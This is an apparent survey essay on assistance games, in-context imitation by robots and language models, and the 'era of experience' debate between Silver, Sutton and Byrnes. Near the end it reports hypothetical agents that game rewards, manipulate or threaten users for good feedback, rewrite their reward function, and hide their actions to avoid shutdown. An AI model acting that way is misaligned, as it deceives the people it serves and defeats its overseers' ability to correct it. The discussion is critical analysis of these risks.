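Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already defined the general problem. An *assistance game* is a task in which a person and an agent share a reward that only the person knows at the start. Formally, it is a tuple

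$$M = \langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of states of the world.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the two actions lead from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible aims. The human observes the true one, $\theta$, and the robot doesn't.
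- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which both players receive.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability of each starting state and aim, which both players know.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward from behaviour, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with it. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning and infers a desire for coffee might try to get coffee for itself, when it should fetch it for the person. The assistance game avoids this because the robot's reward is always the human's. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, which rules out the person deliberately teaching the robot.

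Their example shows why a person would want to teach. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $p$ is the number of paperclips and $q$ the number of staples, the reward is

$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta)\,q$$

Suppose that $\theta = 0.49$, a slight preference for staples. Making two staples earns the human 1.02, and making one of each earns 1.00. If the human makes two staples, a robot that assumes the human is maximising immediate reward concludes only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. If all values of $\theta$ were equally likely beforehand, the robot acts on the average of those that remain, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 in immediate reward and gains 4.1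 from what the robot makes. At the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

A sensible person therefore breaks the assumption that the robot uses to interpret people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. A human who maximised reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A human who chose a route to teach the robot also visited the other good area, and the robot did better afterwards.

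They also prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is the probability it gives to each possible aim. This makes the problem easier, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by a further exponential factor and drops the requirement that the human be rational.

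### One action, two goals

The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. If $b(\theta)$ is its belief before the human acts, then afterwards it is

$$b(\theta \mid a^H) = \frac{\pi_H(a^H \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_H(a^H \mid \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

Here $\pi_H(a^H \mid \theta)$ is the *human model*, the robot's assumption about how likely a person with aim $\theta$ is to take action $a^H$.

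*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) applies this to a person and a robot who build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. The two possible goals are "wide", which needs both remaining blocks at the side, and "tall", which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose that the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in "wide", and the person places a block at the side. Someone working alone towards "wide" would have to do this. Someone working towards "tall" could place either block first, so would do it half of the time. The robot's belief in "wide" becomes

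$$\frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

"Tall" is still twice as likely as "wide", so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person wanted "wide", this is wrong, but no other move by the person would have helped, because a block on top would have convinced the robot that the goal was "tall". In general, the robot's belief in "wide" can rise from a prior of $b$ to at most $2b/(1+b)$, which is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third.

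A robot can get past this ceiling if it assumes that people choose their actions with its reaction in mind. Someone who wants "tall" should place a block on top, because that is unambiguous, so the robot can infer that a block at the side means "wide". If the person is perfectly rational, the probability the robot assigns to "wide" rises to 1 after that single action, whatever it was before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot *pragmatic* and prove that it behaves optimally in games of this kind, where signalling does not reduce performance on the task.

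In most tasks, a single action doesn't reveal what the person wants, so the robot also has to decide when to act. *MindZero* (2026) describes the trade-off for a helper in a simulated construction task. A helper that waits too long has little left to do, while one that commits too early may work towards the wrong goal and have to change course.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible aims. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with about $10^{400}$ possible aims. In a simplified version of the game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten kinds of block, counting air. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes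 the building further away. The plans come from houses that people had built in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some for testing.

They first tried PPO, the algorithm used to train the Goal Cycle agents. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong about where a block belongs, so guessing lost points on average, as it had for the lone agents in Goal Cycle, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The simulated person's actions also affected the shared reward, which made it harder to tell what the assistant had contributed. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding an auxiliary loss for placing the right ones raised the share of the house it built to only 7%. The researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might stop the person from acting so that it could act instead.

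Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search simulates sequences of moves to find out where they lead, but in an assistance game the program knows neither the reward nor what the person will do next. The network in AssistanceZero therefore has four outputs:

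1. which action the assistant should take;
2. how much reward to expect from here on;
3. which kind of block belongs at each position in the plan;
4. what the person will do next.

During a search, the program draws the person's next action from the fourth output and uses the third to estimate the reward. With $h$ for the history so far and $h'$ for the history after the next pair of actions, the estimate is

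$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

The program can compute this without listing $10^{400}$ houses, because the reward adds up block by block and the network predicts each position separately. In training, the simulator supplies the true plan as a target for the third output, much as it supplied the demonstrator's position in GoalCycle3D.

With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's place and break actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well without search after training, so the search mainly helped it learn.

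The simulated person also needs a policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. The two trained only by reinforcement learning built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Three were trained by behaviour cloning on 18 recorded sessions with five people, and in half of those sessions a skilled player acted as the assistant. These clones predicted people well but built too slowly, because their mistakes compounded. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high reward but stays close to what the clone would do. After ten minutes, real people building alone had finished 80% of a house on average. The best-predicting piKL model had finished 75%, the matching clone 41%, and one of the reward-maximising models 99%. The researchers trained their final assistant with the best-predicting piKL model.

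Sixteen people then tested it. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order, without knowing which assistant they had. They rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Network that imitates a human assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Skilled human player | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The GoalCycle3D agent couldn't use this kind of guidance, because in GoalCycle3D a person's action could never change what counted as success.

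However, the imitating network was a weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 simulated building sessions, but it had only about nine recorded sessions from which to learn how a human assistant behaves. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the assistance game works in a large world than that the method beats imitation in general.

### When the model of the person is wrong

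All of these assistants use a model of human behavior to infer what a person wants, so an error in the model leads to an error about what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who can't see a large reward far away and heads for a small one nearby. A robot that assumes the person is roughly rational concludes that the small reward is almost as good as the large one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the robot's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did.

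The robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches someone pick up a pack of peanuts in a supermarket. If the shop had sold out of everything else, the choice would be weak evidence of the person's tastes. In the worst case, the person's choice is, under the true reward, the worst of the options the robot thinks were available, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

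More observation doesn't fix this. If each short-sighted choice doubles the odds of the wrong reward against the right one, five such choices multiply the odds by 32. A robot that never sees the reward gets no signal that its guess is wrong.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can produce a large error in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and in its experiments better models consistently led to better inferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard human models before an agent draws faulty conclusions. They note that real people are much more complicated than any of these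 models.

The obvious reply is to learn the human model from people. Laidlaw and colleagues' results support this, since assistants trained with reward-maximising models of people did worst when paired with other models. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on 283 people. They trained small language-model assistants in conversations with a simulated user whose aim the assistant couldn't see. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, and the other was the same model trained further on text written by real users.

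In participants' head-to-head comparisons, the assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% of the time. The first assistant had also earned higher rewards in training, but only by adapting to a simulated user that was more cooperative and orderly than people are. On a benchmark of real requests, using a larger model as the simulated user produced a better assistant only when that model had been trained on real users. The choice of simulated user made no clear difference on mathematics and programming, where the right answer usually doesn't depend on who asks.

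Simulated users may soon have more influence on assistants. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants did better on a benchmark when the simulated user also supplied the reward than when a separate judge did. With that design, a simulated user that misrepresents what people want would distort both the behaviour the assistant observes and the reward it trains on.

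Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply differently, arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, however accurate its model is, and so gives them more control. The block game shows both the appeal and the drawback of this. Suppose that 20% of people want "wide", as the robot expects. The table gives the share of games that end in the wrong shape, by the same reasoning as before.

| | People who act as if alone | People who choose with the robot in mind |
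|---|---|---|
| Robot that assumes people act as if alone | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 40% | 0% |

The pragmatic robot fails more often with people who don't know that it's looking for signals, because half of those who want "tall" place their first block at the side. But once people learn the convention, they can always get what they want, while people who want "wide" can never get it from the other robot. The argument for the pragmatic robot is therefore strongest for people who use the same robot often. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation. Where the robot starts out strongly biased and acts almost without error, their proof holds only if the person notices extremely small advantages.

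Perhaps the person and the assistant can adapt to each other. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that repeats over many rounds, with an aim that can change each time. Even with ten possible aims and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies. Their algorithms guarantee that, over a long enough run, the pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in the theory of computation. The assistant can learn from the reward it sees after each round, whereas the assistants in LILA and Minecraft have only the person's behaviour to learn from. But the guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed learning rule. The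 sequence of aims must also be fixed in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover people whose wishes change because of what the assistant does.

Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different principals, so that it can't rely on the habits of one. Another remedy is to let the assistant ask questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains language-model assistants on requests with parts deliberately left out, so that they learn to ask for what is missing within a limited number of turns. An answer in words leaves less to infer than the principal's movements do, but the assistant still has to notice that something is missing.

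A more radical response is to stop inferring what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an agent to increase a person's *empowerment*, the influence that the person's actions have on the world. The agent helped simulated partners in a cooking game and a grid world. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming, with an assistant that writes the predictable parts of the code and leaves the decisions to the programmer. The assistant doesn't guess at people's aims, but it still relies on a language model's estimate of what they would write. Empowerment is also a poor guide when someone wants fewer options, as when a person asks a robot to throw out the cigarettes.

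## Robots and language models shown a demonstration at run time

The GoalCycle3D agent learned to copy because copying raised its reward in worlds that contained an expert bot. Robots seldom learn in-context imitation this way. In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly produced it by training a sequence model on recorded demonstrations or by putting a demonstration into the prompt of a pretrained general model. Neither method needs a demonstrator in the learner's world or a hand-written reward for the task.

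*In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to one-shot imitation, in which a system infers the intended behaviour from an example, and meta-reinforcement learning, in which it infers the task from the outcomes of its own actions. GoalCycle3D combined the two, while the robot methods below come mainly from one-shot imitation.

### A demonstration as a prompt

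A language model continues a text by predicting what comes next. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) applied the same idea to a robot arm with a model called ICRT (In-Context Robot Transformer). Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, built on it. At run time, the basic method has four steps:

1. A person drives the robot through the task by remote control. A fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist film it, and the computer records the gripper's position and every movement.
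2. Encoders turn each moment of the recording into tokens, here lists of numbers, one for what the robot sensed and one for what it did. In order, these tokens form the prompt.
3. Someone sets the task up again with the objects in different places. The robot's current images and position follow the prompt.
4. The model predicts the next 16 movements. The robot makes one, adds its new observation to the sequence, and the model predicts again.

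The model's weights stay fixed at run time. Training resembles behaviour cloning with a demonstration added to the input. Researchers join several recordings of the same task into one sequence, treat the first few as the prompt, and penalise the model only for errors in predicting the later ones. *A Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Action Tokenizer for In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2026) uses the same method.

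A model trained like this could still ignore the prompt if it could infer the task from the scene, such as a table holding only a tomato and a bowl. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made sure that every training scene allowed several tasks, so that only the demonstration showed which one to do. Hiding the order of the spheres served the same purpose in GoalCycle3D. In both kinds of training, the demonstration has to supply a fact that the learner can't get elsewhere.

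### Where the gripper is heading

On a crowded table, the same movement can fit several aims. An arm that reaches forward may be going for the tomato or the potato behind it, and a model that matches movements may copy the reach and pick up the wrong object. Nguyen and colleagues' method, ICLR, adds a *visual trace* to every moment of the demonstration. The trace is a line through five points in the camera image, which mark where the gripper will be between now and the end of the recording. In a new attempt, the model first predicts a trace $\hat r_t$ and then the movements:

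$$\hat r_t = f_\theta(D, x_t), \qquad \hat a_{t:t+15} = f_\theta(D, x_t, \hat r_t)$$

Here $D$ is the demonstration with its traces, and $x_t$ is everything recorded in the current attempt so far. Training reduces the errors in both predictions, with the trace given less weight:

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{trace}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues call this reasoning about intent. The term is too strong, since a trace records where the gripper went, not why. But the trace does distinguish the tomato from the potato before the arm reaches either one.

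The tests of the method covered 18 simulated tasks kept out of training, with 150 attempts at each, and 12 new tasks with a real arm, with 10 attempts at each. The real-arm tasks were to poke a named toy or to put one object into a particular container. Some of the objects were new to the robot, and others had appeared in training in different tasks.

| Model | Simulation | Real robot, poking | Real robot, pick and place |
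|---|---|---|---|
| ICRT, without traces | 16.3% | 48.3% | 22.5% |
| Traces predicted, but none in the demonstration | 27.2% | 51.7% | 40.8% |
| ICLR | 33.3% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| ICLR, predicting no trace at run time | 54.1% | 65.0% | 46.7% |

The pick-and-place figures include half a point for picking up the right object without placing it correctly, so they overstate how often the robot completed the task. Traces in the demonstration helped on average in every column. Predicting a new trace at run time helped on the real robot but hurt in simulation, and in the simulated living rooms the full model did worse than ICRT (11.2% against 18.9%). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the simulated layouts varied too little for the model to learn to predict traces well, and that its poor predictions led to bad movements.

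They also examined 20 failures on each of two real tasks. The trace pointed to the wrong place in 40% of the failures on one task and 45% on the other. In the rest, the robot had the right target but failed at the grasp, the placement or the poke.

"Unseen task" has a narrow meaning in this work. *ContextFlow* (2026) acknowledges that it generalises mainly to new objects and layouts in tasks built from similar movements, and *JEDI* (2026) describes the scope of the whole field similarly. A robot that has learned to poke and to pick and place can be shown which object to poke, but it should not be expected to learn to tie a knot from one demonstration.

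More demonstrations don't reliably help, either. On one task, ICLR succeeded in 55% to 65% of attempts with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three. With ten attempts per condition, these differences mean little. The choice of demonstration may matter more. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) studied a robot policy that looks up the recorded frames most similar to its current view. On one task, the most similar demonstration ranked second worst of twenty for success. Choosing five demonstrations by their measured effect on success instead raised the success rate by 7.0 percentage points over 560 paired episodes. To measure that effect, the researchers had to run the robot with many different sets of demonstrations. This is a form of selective social learning in which the researchers, rather than the robot, selected the demonstrations.

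### When a demonstration made things worse

A general language model that accepts images can also control a robot without any training on robot recordings. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that single demonstrations give no aggregate gain when such a model acts directly as the policy. This finding comes from *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose figures are worse than "no gain" suggests.

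Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to control a simulated two-armed robot. At each turn, the model received three camera views and the position of each gripper, then specified the next position for each gripper. Ordinary software moved the arms there. The researchers tested demonstrations on 34 tasks with ten layouts each. Each demonstration showed a correct solution to the same task in a different layout. In one condition, the model received the demonstration as images with the gripper positions, and in the other as a written description.

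| Prompt | Successes in 340 | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 78 (22.9%) | – | – |
| Images and gripper positions | 61 (17.9%) | 31 | 48 |
| Description in words | 44 (12.9%) | 18 | 52 |

If the demonstration had no effect and the 340 pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 31 to 48 would occur about 7% of the time, and one as uneven as 18 to 52 less than once in a thousand. The harm from the written version is therefore hard to attribute to chance, while the harm from images is uncertain. Both results are somewhat weaker than these figures imply because attempts at the same task resemble one another. Each condition also had only one attempt per layout.

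Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiment doesn't show which is right. Astra may already have understood the task and lacked only precision, which an example doesn't supply. Or it may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new layout. Even without a demonstration, the prompt contained the instruction, a description of the task and the stages of scoring, which gives some support to the first explanation. Astra's position was similar to that of Borsa and colleagues' learner, which gained nothing from its teacher when it could see the goal. On the 15 tasks that Astra never solved without help, it succeeded in 2 of 150 attempts with images and in none with words.

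*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with the same model on real robots. Without a demonstration, Astra failed all three attempts to pick up a towel and all three to pick up a notebook. With a video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each. If the video made no difference, all four successes would occur in the attempts with a video about 3% of the time. This is encouraging, but there were only twelve attempts, and those with the video still took 16 to 19 minutes on average.

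The type of demonstration mattered for tasks that need careful contact. Astra never unscrewed a bottle cap without a demonstration. It succeeded in two of three attempts with a video of a robot doing the task, and in all three when it also had the robot's recorded movements. For removing and reinserting a plug, the video alone didn't help. With the movements added, the paper's results table lists two successes in three attempts, but a sentence in the text reports none.

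Bao and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes partly from showing the whole demonstration at once. Their agent, also based on Astra, leaves grasping to a separately trained robot policy and keeps written notes about earlier attempts. They divided one recorded demonstration per task into stages and short clips, which the agent could open as needed. Success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 92.6% to 96.5%, though the lower figure came from another group's runs. On long tasks with the objects moved, the agent succeeded in 72% of episodes with notes alone, 66% with the whole video and 84% when it could look up clips.

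In one episode, the gripper closed on top of a coffee pot. The agent opened the demonstration clip of that grasp, saw that the demonstrator had taken the pot by its handle, and did the same. In a sample of 100 times the agent opened a clip, 68 followed a step that had gone wrong. But in failed episodes, the agent kept returning to a step that the robot couldn't carry out, and it opened 21 clips on average, compared with about 4 in successful episodes.

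### Rewards in the prompt

Instead of a demonstration, a prompt can contain the model's own earlier attempts, each with the reward it earned. If the model improves from one attempt to the next, it appears to be doing reinforcement learning without any change to its weights. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether the rewards contribute to this improvement.

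Researchers gave a language model programming problems and text-based science tasks, and added each attempt and its reward to the prompt for the next attempt. The model did better with this record than without it. They then reversed the rewards, so that the worst attempts appeared best. In other runs they replaced the rewards with random numbers or left them out. The model improved almost as much in every case, though on the programming problems it did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones.

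To measure what the model takes from an attempt $\tau$, they compared how probable it is with and without $\tau$ in the set of remembered attempts $M$, for the same problem $q$:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

The logarithms are averages per token. For the worst attempt in the set, shown without a reward, $\Delta$ was 0.416, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. Attaching the attempt's true, low reward reduced $\Delta$ to 0.360, and labelling the attempt as the best raised it to 0.474. The model responded to rewards in the right direction, but the largest shift was about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt without a reward. Even with the low reward attached, the model became more likely to repeat the bad attempt, whereas a policy-gradient learner would have become less likely to repeat it.

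Other changes had more influence. When the researchers moved the best attempt to the end of the prompt, the model copied it in 13.2% of its answers, up from 3.0%. An instruction to try something different barely reduced copying. Scrambling the steps within the remembered attempts did little harm, but replacing those attempts with attempts at another task did a lot. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning is a special case of in-context learning from examples, not reinforcement learning.

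A further test covered 360 model-problem pairs across six models. Past attempts helped in 147 pairs, and true rewards beat both random and reversed rewards in only 14 of those. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would still come first in about a third of the 147. Ties counted against true rewards and must have been common, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models, none of which had been trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. The simpler GoalCycle3D agent, by contrast, learned to use its own points because doing so had raised its reward during training. Kwon and colleagues' result therefore shows what ordinary language models do with rewards in a prompt, but not what a model could learn to do with them.

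### Recordings or a shared world

The two routes to in-context imitation rely on people at different stages. The GoalCycle3D agent needed a reward and an expert bot but no human data. Nguyen and colleagues recorded 825 human demonstrations of 15 simple tasks on one table, and a new task still needs a new demonstration. A general language model needs no robot demonstrations for training, but it has already learned from a great deal of human text and images. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect its training data, so they can't claim that the skills in their videos were new to the model.

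The viewpoint also differs. In ICLR, the person demonstrates with the robot's own arm while the robot's cameras film it, so the robot can make all the recorded movements. This first-person recording avoids the correspondence problem, which was mild in GoalCycle3D. The problem is harder in Cheng and colleagues' videos of people because human hands and robot grippers move differently. The gain from adding recorded robot movements suggests that Astra only partly solved it. Nguyen and colleagues say their own method can't yet learn from human videos.

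The clearest advantage of recordings is that the robot doesn't have to remember the demonstration. The GoalCycle3D agent sometimes forgot the route once its demonstrator had left, whereas a recording stays in the robot's prompt for the whole attempt and can be loaded again the next day. The robot still has to find the right part of the recording, and the poor results with whole videos show that this is difficult.

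A robot trained to copy recordings has less freedom to improve on them. ICLR's training penalises any departure from the recorded movements, including a shorter path to the same bowl. The robot can retry a failed grasp, but nothing in its training favours a better method than the demonstrator's. The simpler GoalCycle3D agent had its own reward and eventually outperformed the bot it learned from. A prompted language model falls between the two. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the directions of the robot's coordinates, Astra still picked up the object in four of eight layouts, and in one of them it noted that it had confused forward with back. It had no demonstration and corrected itself from what it saw, though the altered limits in its instructions may have given it a hint.

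The same lack of freedom can preserve behavior that a person wants. A reward-trained agent may drop a habit that doesn't increase its reward, such as lifting a pot by its handle when any grip would score the same. A model trained to match recordings will reproduce the habit as faithfully as the rest of the demonstration, along with any mistake that the demonstrator always makes.

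## Whether people can still guide agents that learn from experience

Methods that train on recordings need human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect people to have less influence through such data as agents come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning team for more than a decade, and Sutton helped invent policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms used to train the Goal Cycle agents.

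They give three reasons for moving away from human data. First, AI systems have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. Second, existing data can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Third, human data passes on human errors. An agent that had learned physics from the experts of a thousand years ago would have explained the world in theistic terms, and could have corrected this only by interacting with the world.

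Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another hundred million by trial and error with a proof checker. This shows that an agent can generate far more data from experience than people gave it, but AlphaProof had human proofs to start from and a checker that gives a definite verdict and allows any number of failed attempts. In an interview with Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton separates mathematics from the physical world, where an agent has to learn what its actions lead to.

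### A reward that the user can adjust

Developers often train language models on people's judgments of answers that nobody has tried out. An expert who judges a cake by its recipe will never reward a good recipe that looks bad to her. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which are based on what happened, such as an exam result or a resting heart rate. A person can supply a grounded reward by eating the cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An agent can therefore learn entirely from experience and still receive guidance from people, as a dog does.

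To let people choose the goal, Silver and Sutton propose learning at two levels. Write $x_t$ for the signals from the environment at step $t$, and $u_t$ for what the user has said and done so far. A neural network with weights $\phi$ turns them into a reward, and the agent learns the policy that earns the most of it:

$$r_t = R_\phi(x_t, u_t), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

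The upper level then adjusts $\phi$ to improve $F$, the user's feedback on the resulting behaviour:

$$\max_\phi\ F(\pi_\phi)$$

If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user then complains of exhaustion, it could give more weight to sleep. This way, a little human feedback would direct a lot of autonomous learning. The essay describes its proposal only in words, without an algorithm or an experiment, so the formulas are one interpretation of it.

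Silver and Sutton claim some safety benefits for this design. An agent could notice that people are distressed and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward function step by step before it did much harm. Trials in the physical world also take time, which may slow self-improvement. But they acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which don't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret.

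### What a capable agent might do with it

Byrnes (2025), who has worked for years on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he gives three main arguments for why he expects the plan for controlling it to fail.

The first concerns *specification gaming*, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. If the reward counts the steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or threaten the user into giving good feedback. The upper level can only choose among reward functions, and Byrnes thinks that all the available ones would lead a strong agent to behave dangerously.

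His second argument is about goal misgeneralisation. An agent that plans ahead compares plans using a learned estimate of their value, since the actual reward arrives only after it acts. The estimate may be badly wrong for a plan unlike any it has tried. For most plans, the reward corrects the estimate in time for the next attempt, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function.

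The third argument is that present success may be misleading. When a reinforcement-learning agent misbehaves today, its developers switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off as an obstacle and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it was doing.

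These arguments are about future systems, and they differ in strength. The paint shaker shows how an agent could exploit one badly chosen signal. The snake-pit claim holds only if all the available combinations fail, and examples can't establish that. Byrnes himself thinks a safe reward function probably exists. Silver and Sutton haven't specified a reward function that anyone could examine for flaws. They rely on the upper level to repair mistakes, which works only if the agent doesn't tamper with the user's feedback or the reward function.

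A shorter horizon might help, since an agent rewarded only for the next hour has little reason to gather resources for a scheme that takes years. Byrnes replies that this would also remove the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive. A commenter on his post suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway, because agents that cheat won't become very capable. Byrnes answered that ordinary debugging can deal with today's cheating, so success there would be little evidence about stronger agents. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that future reward functions will be written in code, whereas today's developers can often state what they want in plain language. Silver and Sutton's reward network would partly address this objection by taking the user's words as an input, but someone would still have to write the network's training objective.

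On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagined a system told to make paperclips. If its overall goal were human well-being, he said, signs of distress would make it change course before it covered the world in paperclips. He added that the research was "not there yet". Byrnes objects that an agent could reduce the signs of distress without reducing the distress itself.

### New companies

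Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reported in April that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, before it had an established commercial product. In September, it hired six more people as "cofounders", some of them from DeepMind (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes its goal as agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us".

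Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* promises a system with "No pre-training. No imitation." Taken literally, this would exclude learning from human recordings, but not necessarily copying people. The GoalCycle3D agent learned to copy without pre-training or a reward for imitating. A company could therefore avoid human data and still let people teach its agents by example, if it put suitable demonstrators in the training worlds.

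Silver plans to have agents meet others in simulation. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he says this will let researchers see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. This should reveal some problems, but good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in situations the simulation left out. The GoalCycle3D agent, for example, seemed to have the right goal until researchers paired it with an anti-expert.

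### The case for company

Some researchers also expect human data to run short but propose social interaction as the remedy. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) argue that the bottleneck in AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating new data. They point out that competition, social learning and cumulative culture have kept producing novelty among animals and people, and propose that interacting agents could do the same for AI. Their argument is a reason to train agents alongside others, but those others needn't be human, and a group of programs could keep generating novelty without any person guiding it.

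The experiments with demonstrators suggest that a person can teach an agent without first building a dataset, although training in GoalCycle3D did need a bot that knew every solution. They also suggest that teaching can be fast, because the agent can adapt to the person within an episode. Silver and Sutton count this kind of in-context adaptation as reinforcement learning too.

Demonstrators can also guide exploration, and the evidence for this is the strongest. In both Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D, learners that trained without a demonstrator got stuck. Silver and Sutton want exploration that finds behaviours "radically different from human priors", but an agent may first need a human example to reach the situations where it could discover them.

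Patel puts a stronger version of this to Sutton, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to make bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely. Each generation has to imitate its elders first and can then make small improvements. Sutton accepts this but calls imitation "a small thing" on top of trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. He expects digital agents to gain far more by copying what one agent has learned into another than by learning from people.

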